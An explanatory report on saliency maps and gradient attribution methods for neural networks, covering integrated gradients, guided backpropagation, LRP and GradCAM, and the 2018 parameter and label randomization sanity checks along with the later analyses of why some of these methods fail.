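# Sanity checks for saliency maps and the use of gradient attribution on text models

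## What is a saliency map, and how is one computed?

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's output. Each pixel gets a score, which the map shows as brightness or colour. Attribution is the broader term for scoring the parts of any kind of input. Researchers have used saliency maps to debug image classifiers and to show eye specialists which parts of a retinal scan influenced a network's grading of it. The technique has been used on deep image classifiers since 2013, and researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much the maps reveal about the network.

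An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called the class score or logit, for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer, and a final step (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The network computes the logits from the pixels through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers correct.

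S(x) is the logit of one class at image x, and xᵢ is a single pixel value. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the pixels.

An attribution can measure either how sensitive the logit is to a pixel or how much the pixel contributed to the logit. In a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the sensitivity to x₁ is the weight w₁, while the contribution of x₁ is the product w₁x₁. If w₁ is 5 and x₁ is 0, the sensitivity is 5 and the contribution is 0. Both measures are exact for a linear model. Deep networks are not linear, and the methods below extend one measure or the other to them in different ways.

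### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took up the sensitivity question. Close to a given image, they replaced the network with its best linear approximation, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

Gradient: Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman dropped the gradient's signs and, for a colour pixel, kept the largest of the three magnitudes. They used logits instead of probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, but not with the object's location. Even so, boxes drawn from its saliency maps had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 object-finding contest, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had been trained for the task. So the maps contain information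 about where objects are, but this result doesn't establish whether they also show what the network relied on.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the slopes at a single pixel swung widely, although the network went on classifying the image correctly. They suspected that the slope at any one point is partly an accident of small-scale wiggles in the function, and they averaged it over n noisy copies of the image:

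SmoothGrad: Eᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∂S(x + gⱼ)/∂xᵢ, where each gⱼ is fresh random noise

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might instead be accurate because the network does depend on scattered pixels, a possibility that a smoother picture doesn't rule out.

They also found that how a map is displayed matters a good deal. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive slope is evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. On photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps, probably because the same evidence can have opposite signs, as with a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one. In this report, signed attributions keep their plus and minus signs, and absolute attributions keep only their magnitudes.

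### Saturation, worked by hand

The simplest answer to the contribution question copies the linear model and multiplies each slope by the pixel value:

Gradient times input: Eᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient can miss inputs that matter when the output has stopped responding to small changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a toy network of the kind f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), which needs only one ReLU because it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is at its maximum of 1. A small change to either input leaves the output the same, so the gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad also gives practically zero unless the noise is large enough to bring the sum below 1. Deleting one input at a time also shows no effect, since f(0, 1)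 and f(1, 0) are both still 1. But deleting both reduces the output to 0, so together the two inputs account for all of it.

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gets round this by looking at slopes elsewhere. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

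IG: Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the toy network, with baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1, and the inputs sum to 2α. While α is below ½, the sum is below 1 and the slope with respect to each input is 1. After that, the output is flat and each slope is 0, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the change in each input, 1 − 0, gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.5 each. The scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0).

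A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within about 5%, and advise users to check the total of the attributions and add points if it is off. For example, with 20 points in the toy network, and the slope at the corner taken as 0 (the usual convention), nine of the 20 slopes equal 1, so each input gets 0.45 and the total is 0.9 instead of 1.

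The factor in front, x or x − x′, is the input multiplier, and it has two side effects. The first comes from the baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. Any black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero however the network uses it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is a problem when the picture shows a blackbird. Some researchers average the results from a black and a white baseline, and others use training images as baselines. Choosing a baseline for text is even harder, and a later section covers it. Smilkov and colleagues noticed the second effect: a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Multiplying by the image makes maps crisper, but some of that crispness may come from the image itself.

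### DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation and GradCAM

Several methods also work backward through the network but propagate something other than the ordinary gradient. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes those differences back layer by layer. It also gives 0.5 and 0.5 on the toy network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each one contributed in the forward pass. It repeats this down to the pixels, keeping the total constant. In its original form, without adjustments for numerical stability, LRP gives the same map as gradient times input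 up to a scaling factor.

Guided backpropagation makes a blunter change. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through if the ReLU's own input was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the signal coming back must be positive too. With z for the ReLU's input on the forward pass and r for the signal arriving from above on the backward pass, the rules are:

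Gradient: pass on r if z > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation: pass on r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation produces strikingly sharp pictures, but they no longer show gradients. Springenberg and colleagues called the quantity an "imputed version" of the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the method can miss inputs that plainly matter, using the network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). At the input (3, 1), the output is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it, so the gradient is (1, −1). The signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is negative, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives x₂ a score of zero, making the scores (1, 0).

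GradCAM stops before it gets to the pixels. Image classifiers of this period are convolutional: their layers slide small filters over the picture, and each filter k leaves behind a grid of activations Aₖ, its feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the logit over the Z positions of each grid to get one weight per filter, and added up the grids with those weights:

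GradCAM weight: wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

GradCAM map: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The outer ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For two standard networks of the time, the resulting map is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. A map this coarse can show where a cat is but not whether its stripes mattered. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided GradCAM. They needed both maps because guided backpropagation alone barely distinguishes between classes. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost identical, so they can hardly explain why the network would choose one class over the other.

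### What the axioms guarantee

With so many methods giving different maps, some way of choosing is necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted experiments for this purpose, because when a map looks wrong one cannot easily tell whether the method has failed or the network really does behave oddly. They wrote down properties that any attribution ought to have. Three of them do most of the work:

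- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides are built.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance because the chain rule, which multiplies slopes from layer to layer, does not hold in general for finite differences. For example, the network g above can be rewritten as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) without changing its output for any input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the original network, but 2 and −1 in the rewritten one. IG gives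 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

IG satisfies all three. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, also argued that, with a few more axioms, only methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input could qualify, and that the straight line was the natural path. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. It borrows a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share, and neither condition holds in a neural network. The theorem holds with an added axiom, that no feature may get a negative score when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Many methods still qualify, since averages over different paths also satisfy the axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from cost sharing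 gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct as usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

The axioms also guarantee less than their names suggest. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a method that assigned the entire difference in output to the top-left pixel would be complete but useless. Bach and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in LRP's constant total, which by itself doesn't determine a unique attribution or guarantee a meaningful one. A complete attribution also doesn't show what will happen if the input changes. In the saturated toy network, IG gives x₁ a score of 0.5, yet raising x₁, or lowering it as far as 0, doesn't change the output.

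Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalised this observation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered a user who reads an attribution to learn how the network behaves near a particular input, for instance whether raising a feature raises the output. They proved that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as IG is, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. Linear means, roughly, that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The scores depend on the network's behaviour all the way out to the baseline, so one can build two networks that behave in opposite ways around the input and adjust them further out until their attributions match.

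The proof concerns the worst case over a rich class of networks, so IG may still do well on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model many times with altered inputs. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes, even though IG was designed to improve on it. IG answers a different question. It divides up the difference in output between the input and a baseline, though people often read it as a forecast of what changing the input would do.

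### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that readers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model arrived at it. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, so they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

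Much of the early evidence for saliency maps was that they looked plausible to people. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. This preference makes sense if the network uses the object. But if the network has learned to recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath, the better map highlights the leaf, and a human inspector will rate it lower.

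Saliency maps for an ordinary network can't be checked against a right answer, because nobody knows which features actually influence the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes these features from the ones that really determine the label in the world. People can often identify the features that determine the label by drawing a box around the object, but judging a saliency map requires knowing which features influence the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to assess its explanations, they would not need explanations.

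*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) observes that most datasets still lack ground-truth maps, so researchers often experiment on the network instead, for example by masking the highly scored pixels and checking whether the logit drops. These experiments are only a partial substitute, because a photograph with masked pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the logit may drop for that reason alone.

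*Feature salience* (2026) warns that the structures people hope to see highlighted, such as lesions in a brain scan, often stand out from their surroundings anyway, so a method that simply picked out whatever is visually prominent would seem to work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no information about the network or its training. Several of the maps looked much like the edge detector's output. This suggested scrambling the network's weights to see whether the map changes, a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map.

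## What did the 2018 randomization tests do, and which methods failed?

Adebayo and colleagues borrowed the randomization test from statistics, where it compares a real result with results from scrambled versions of the same experiment. In the parameter randomization test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map for the same image, and measured how similar it was to the original map. In the data randomization test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network on the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

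A network with random weights can't recognise anything, but it still turns an image into class scores. Those scores have gradients with respect to the pixels, so every method can still produce a map. In a linear model, for instance, the gradient is the weights, so changing the weights changes the map. A network stores what it learned in its weights, so if a method gives the same map whatever the weights are, the map contains nothing the network learned in training.

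The tests can rule out methods that are unsuitable for a task. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that don't change its output. Whether an invariance matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a fault in a trained network needs a map that changes when the network does, so a method that ignores the weights is no use to them. The same method might suit someone who only wants to know what the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) does to an image.

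Passing the tests proves much less about a method than failing them. A program that used a model's weights to seed a random-number generator and drew the resulting noise as a picture would easily pass the parameter randomization test, but its pictures would be worthless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Randomizing the weights

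The main network was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adebayo and colleagues used a public copy, which had the right class among its top five answers for 93.9% of test photographs. They also trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. In the fully connected networks, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. On the digits, the convolutional design reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the fully connected design reached 98.7%.

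Cascading randomization starts at the output and moves down towards the pixels. In Inception v3, the first step randomizes only the weights of the layer that computes the logits. The second step also randomizes the weights of the block below, a group of filters of different sizes. After 17 steps, no learned weights remain. At every step, Adebayo and colleagues computed a new map and compared it with the original map.

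The first step alone reduces the network to guessing, because its logits no longer have any learned connection to the classes. A map that reflects the network's reasons for its answer should therefore change immediately. The later steps show how much of the map depends on the lower layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. The random weights were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with extreme values cut off. Drawing them from a uniform distribution instead gave the same results.

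Cascading randomization can't isolate the effect of a lower layer, because every layer above it has already been randomized. So Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

### Measuring whether a map has changed

They compared maps by eye and with four numerical measures:

- The absolute Spearman correlation drops the signs, ranks the pixels of each map by score, and correlates the two rankings, so that 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
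- The signed Spearman correlation does the same with the signs kept, so a strongly negative pixel ranks at the bottom instead of near the top.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) measure counts the directions of the edges in each 16 by 16 pixel cell of a map, and correlates the counts from the two maps.

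The "gradients" in the last name are changes of brightness across a picture and have nothing to do with the slopes of the network.

The two Spearman measures can give very different results. If four pixels score (4, 3, 2, 1) before randomization and (4, −3, −2, 1) afterwards, the absolute correlation is 1 and the signed correlation is 0.2. The two maps would be identical if drawn as absolute values, even though two of the four pixels have gone from counting for the class to counting against it.

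Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs, because these measures suit natural images, and they kept the signs of the scores. They also rescaled all the maps to the range from −1 to 1. Rescaling removes the total of the scores, so none of the four measures could detect a change in it. For IG, completeness ties that total to the network's output. The researchers defended the rescaling by arguing that a viewer can't see the total in a picture.

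*Sanity checks for saliency maps* compared gradient, IG and gradient times input maps for 50 photographs with pure noise, to find out what its measures give for unrelated maps. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero. A high value in the main experiment therefore indicates a real resemblance, but the resemblance doesn't necessarily come from the network. Two IG maps of one photograph have the photograph in common, and the comparison with noise doesn't account for that.

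### Which maps changed with the weights

The plain gradient passed. Its maps changed as the cascading randomization moved down through the network, and Adebayo and colleagues describe it as sensitive to the weights. GradCAM also passed, but not on every measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed at the top of the range, as did those of the methods that failed, so the verdict on GradCAM depends on how much weight one gives to SSIM.

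Guided backpropagation failed the tests. Its maps did not change on any of the networks or datasets, however much of the network was randomized, and they barely changed when single layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also tried it on Inception v4, a related network, trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They drew a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, gave the network completely random weights, and drew the map again. The two maps are almost indistinguishable, so a doctor could take the second as a guide to how the network judged the child's age, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about bones.

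Adebayo and colleagues reported the same failure for Guided GradCAM, but this result is less secure. GradCAM's map is one of the two factors in Guided GradCAM, and it changed, so one would expect the product to change too, at least in which regions are bright. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer noted that the Guided GradCAM pictures in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. In one of them, GradCAM's map was zero in the top left corner, so the product should have been zero there too, but it wasn't. The reviewer concluded that these maps appeared to be incorrect. The final paper still reports that Guided GradCAM doesn't respond to the weights.

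The results for IG and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. Their maps of a junco still showed the bird's shape after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this visual similarity, but the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed correlation curves for IG, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide.

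By the signed measure, IG was as sensitive to the weights as the gradient, one of the two methods that passed. IG differs from the gradient in its absolute correlation and in how its maps look. Much of the resemblance that remains after randomization comes from the input image, which IG and gradient times input both multiply into the map. A person looking at an absolute map of the junco would see a bird whether or not the network had learned anything, but a program reading the signed scores would get very different numbers from the trained and randomized networks. When one layer was randomized at a time, the object's outline also survived in both IG and gradient times input, whichever layer was random.

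One reviewer's main complaint was that every method in the submitted draft was a version of the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues responded by testing more methods. The appendix of the final paper includes DeepLIFT, LRP and a method that looks for the parts of an image whose removal changes the output. They group DeepLIFT and LRP with IG because all three approximate gradient times input in ReLU networks.

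### Training on shuffled labels

The data randomization test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels that the network learned from its training data. A map could respond to the weights and still reveal nothing about this relationship. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on them produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanations couldn't be about what connects a scan to its diagnosis.

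Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks on the shuffled sets until training accuracy was above 95%. A large network can reach this accuracy by memorising the arbitrary label for each picture. On new pictures the networks did no better than guessing. Their weights came from real training, unlike those in the first test, but encoded no rule for telling a 3 from an 8. The researchers then drew saliency maps for the same test pictures with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels.

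The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. GradCAM's maps also changed, breaking up into less connected patches. Guided backpropagation's result was less clear-cut than in the first test. Its maps changed visibly but still highlighted parts of the picture that a person would find plausible, and for a handwritten 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores across most of the digit. The IG and gradient times input maps again changed mainly in their signs. The digit's shape remained so clear that Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake a map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where multiplying by the input leaves the whole black background blank.

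This test is weaker evidence than the first. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the same features might help a network both memorise a picture and classify it. If so, an accurate map would look similar in both cases, and the similarity wouldn't be a fault in the method. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see some difference, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the point after reading the response to the reviews. The test also used only small pictures with plain backgrounds. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later objected more broadly that the choice of tasks confounds the results.

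### The comparison with an edge detector

The best-known figure in Adebayo and colleagues' paper compares saliency maps from seven methods with the output of an edge detector on the same photographs of a junco, some corn and a wheaten terrier. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that responded least to randomization, produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM).

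"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps for a full photograph with the maps for its edges alone. The edges-only version is the photograph multiplied by the edge detector's output, which blacks out everything else. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced maps for this version that looked much like those for the full photograph.

The comparison also shows how easily confirmation bias can arise, since most people expect a dog classifier to use the dog's outline.

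All three reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had reservations about how far the comparison between saliency maps and an edge detector's output goes. One thought the two were only somewhat similar and noted that the differences could reflect the network. Another found the resemblance unsurprising, since neural networks do process edges and shapes, and asked for measurements instead of a visual impression. The final paper gives SSIM and HOG figures for the similarity. The third made a similar point about a very simple convolutional network that the paper also analyses. Such a network is more or less an edge detector itself, so a map full of edges might describe it correctly.

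These objections are fair. If a network recognises dogs by their outlines, its saliency maps should show outlines, so resembling an edge detector's output can't count against them. The stronger evidence against guided backpropagation is that its outlines stay the same when the weights are random, so they can't show what the network learned to look for.

### The workshop paper and the common summary

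Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had made a stronger claim in a shorter workshop paper earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They wrote that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks, and they made no exception for the plain gradient. They tested 200 images per dataset, with the ImageNet images drawn from ten varied classes. Their only numerical measure was the Spearman correlation, computed on absolute values. The correlations for the gradient and IG fell at first but then held steady as the cascade went through the middle blocks of Inception v3.

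Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper, traced IG's high correlation to the omission of the attributions' signs and to black pixels, which IG always scores as zero. The longer paper replaced the workshop version and set out to address these concerns. It reports both signed and absolute correlations and lists the gradient as passing. It also narrows the general claim about explanations to separate findings about particular methods.

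Later accounts have often returned to something closer to the first version, saying that most saliency methods failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed and that the others gave visually very similar results whether or not the network had been properly trained. The count of two matches the 2018 paper's own list, but the description of the rest is too broad. The main experiments cover eight methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, IG, IG averaged over noisy copies of the image, guided backpropagation, GradCAM and Guided GradCAM. Adebayo and colleagues explicitly say that two of these, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. SmoothGrad isn't on their list of passes, but its maps changed substantially when the labels were random. The maps from IG and gradient times input still looked like the object but lost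 their signs, which is a different problem from not changing at all.

A reviewer's summary of the submitted draft already grouped IG with guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps stay very similar under random weights. That grouping is defensible if the maps are viewed only as absolute values, but it leaves out the signed result. Other accounts change the list of methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, among the methods that failed in the 2018 experiments. Adebayo and colleagues mention deconvolution as the method that guided backpropagation builds on and cite other researchers' theoretical work on it, but they report no results for it.

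"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" draws a more modest conclusion than summaries of it suggest. It was meant as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". It states firmly that a method that fails can't support tasks that require faithfulness to the model or to the data. This applies only to those tasks, and the paper doesn't promise that methods that pass are suitable for them. One reviewer had asked for recommended methods, but the final paper only lists which methods passed and failed. Another reviewer thought the tests could identify bad explanations but couldn't really identify good ones, so designing methods to pass them wouldn't advance the field much.

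Researchers now routinely run the parameter randomization test on new methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test among its metrics, with variants that randomize the network all at once, layer by layer, or from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the test as one of several diagnostics and acknowledges that the top-down version has important shortcomings. Its experiment put random weights into the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and compared maps from before and after. For SplitLRP, one of the paper's new methods and a variant of LRP, the two sets of maps had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00, so the maps hardly depended on what those three layers had learned.

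## Why do some methods ignore the weights they are meant to explain?

Guided backpropagation produces much the same map whether a network's upper layers have learned or random weights. Integrated gradients (IG) maps keep the outline of the object even in an untrained network. Researchers have found several causes. Guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the image. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) blend the signal from the upper layers until it no longer affects the pattern of the map. IG and gradient times input multiply the image into the result. Even a single convolution with random weights can also respond to edges.

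### Guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. N filters slide over the image, a ReLU follows each one, and a final layer adds up the results to give the class logits. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Nie and colleagues proved that if N is large enough, the rescaled map s(x) for any class is approximately:

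Guided backpropagation: s(x) ≈ x

Plain gradient: s(x) ≈ random noise

To see why, take one filter w at one position, where it covers a small patch y of the image. On the forward pass it produces ReLU(w·y), which the final layer multiplies by a weight v. On the backward pass, the filter adds v times w to that part of the map if w·y is positive, and nothing otherwise. Filters with a positive w·y all point at least slightly in the direction of the patch, while their other components are as likely to point one way as the other and cancel out. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector, then, counting inactive filters as zero:

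Average of w over all filters = c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

This average is the patch itself, apart from its scale. The plain gradient doesn't reveal it, because v is positive for about half of the filters and negative for the rest, so their contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, a step that Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU. The remaining contributions have the same sign, so they add up to produce a copy of each patch, and the overlapping copies form the image. The choice of class makes no difference, since any set of random final weights has the same average.

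Guided backpropagation needs both ReLU conditions to reproduce the image. Deconvolution, an older, related method, applies only the backward condition, and in this simple network it produces noise. It starts to reproduce the image when the network also has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The backward signal then reaches mostly the filters that were active, much as it would with the forward condition.

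The result also depends on the filters being small. The average is accurate only if there are enough filters, and an error of ε requires roughly p/ε² of them, where p is the number of weights in a filter and smaller factors are left out. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit covers the whole image, so p is 12,288 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and the same formula gives over a million units. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

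The theorem covers only random weights, and Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deeper random networks. In VGG16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the image in fine detail. In the trained network, it recovers only part of the image. Learned filters in the first layer respond to edges, so flat patches tend to drop out, and higher convolutional layers remove more of the background. When Nie and colleagues loaded the learned weights from the bottom up, the map kept changing through the convolutional layers but hardly changed when they added the fully connected layers at the top. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

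Guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers, which doesn't fit the 2018 finding that its maps never changed. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced part of that finding to a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the early layers were random. Their own guided backpropagation maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer. The method therefore still fails the test, but the claim that its maps stay the same however much of the network is random is too strong.

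### Passing back only positive relevance

LRP's original rule uses both positive and negative contributions, which tends to give noisy maps. A popular variant, LRP-α1β0, uses only the positive ones. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j in the layer above, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero, unit i receives the relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ ) × Rⱼ

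For a given image, this step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the full backward pass does this once per layer, with a different matrix each time. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of these matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column, as the number of layers grows.

A network with two units per layer shows the effect. Suppose every layer has the matrix A, written row by row:

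A = [[0.9, 0.5], [0.1, 0.5]]

The first column means that the first unit above gives 90% of its relevance to the first unit below and 10% to the second. The second unit above divides its relevance equally. Over two and five layers, the products are:

A² = [[0.86, 0.70], [0.14, 0.30]]

A⁵ ≈ [[0.835, 0.825], [0.165, 0.175]]

After n layers, the columns of Aⁿ differ by 0.4ⁿ, which is 0.4 for one layer, 0.16 for two and about 0.01 for five. If all the relevance starts in the first unit at the top, the two inputs get 83.5% and 16.5% of it after five layers. If it all starts in the second unit, they get 82.5% and 17.5%, which would look the same in a picture. The upper layers can still change the total relevance, but rescaling the map for display removes that difference too.

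The columns move together because each new column is a sum of the old columns with no negative coefficients, so it lies between them. Negative entries could push the columns apart again. The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation, the product of random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG16 reached rank 1, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each unit passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood.

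Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks with a metric they call cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance scores at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both down through the network, and calculated the cosine similarity between them at every layer. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image on a small six-layer network, VGG16, and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with shortcut connections between layers. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity came within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

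Sixt and colleagues found convergence in every method they tested that changes the backpropagation rule, except DeepLIFT and the original LRP rule. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop converged because they use the same positive rule as LRP-α1β0. PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of a unit's input is signal and which is noise, also converged, but the evidence is partly experimental because they couldn't prove that it must. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad, which discards all but the largest backward signals, converged too, but the matrix proof doesn't cover these three because what they discard depends on the backward signal.

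The original LRP rule doesn't converge because it amounts to gradient times input, and the gradient keeps its negative values. Adebayo and colleagues tested only a version close to this rule, while Sixt and colleagues list other versions among the methods that fail. Including some negative relevance doesn't necessarily prevent convergence. LRP-α2β1, a common compromise that doubles the positive part and subtracts the negative part, still converged. LRP-α5β4 converged less on VGG16 but gave noisier maps.

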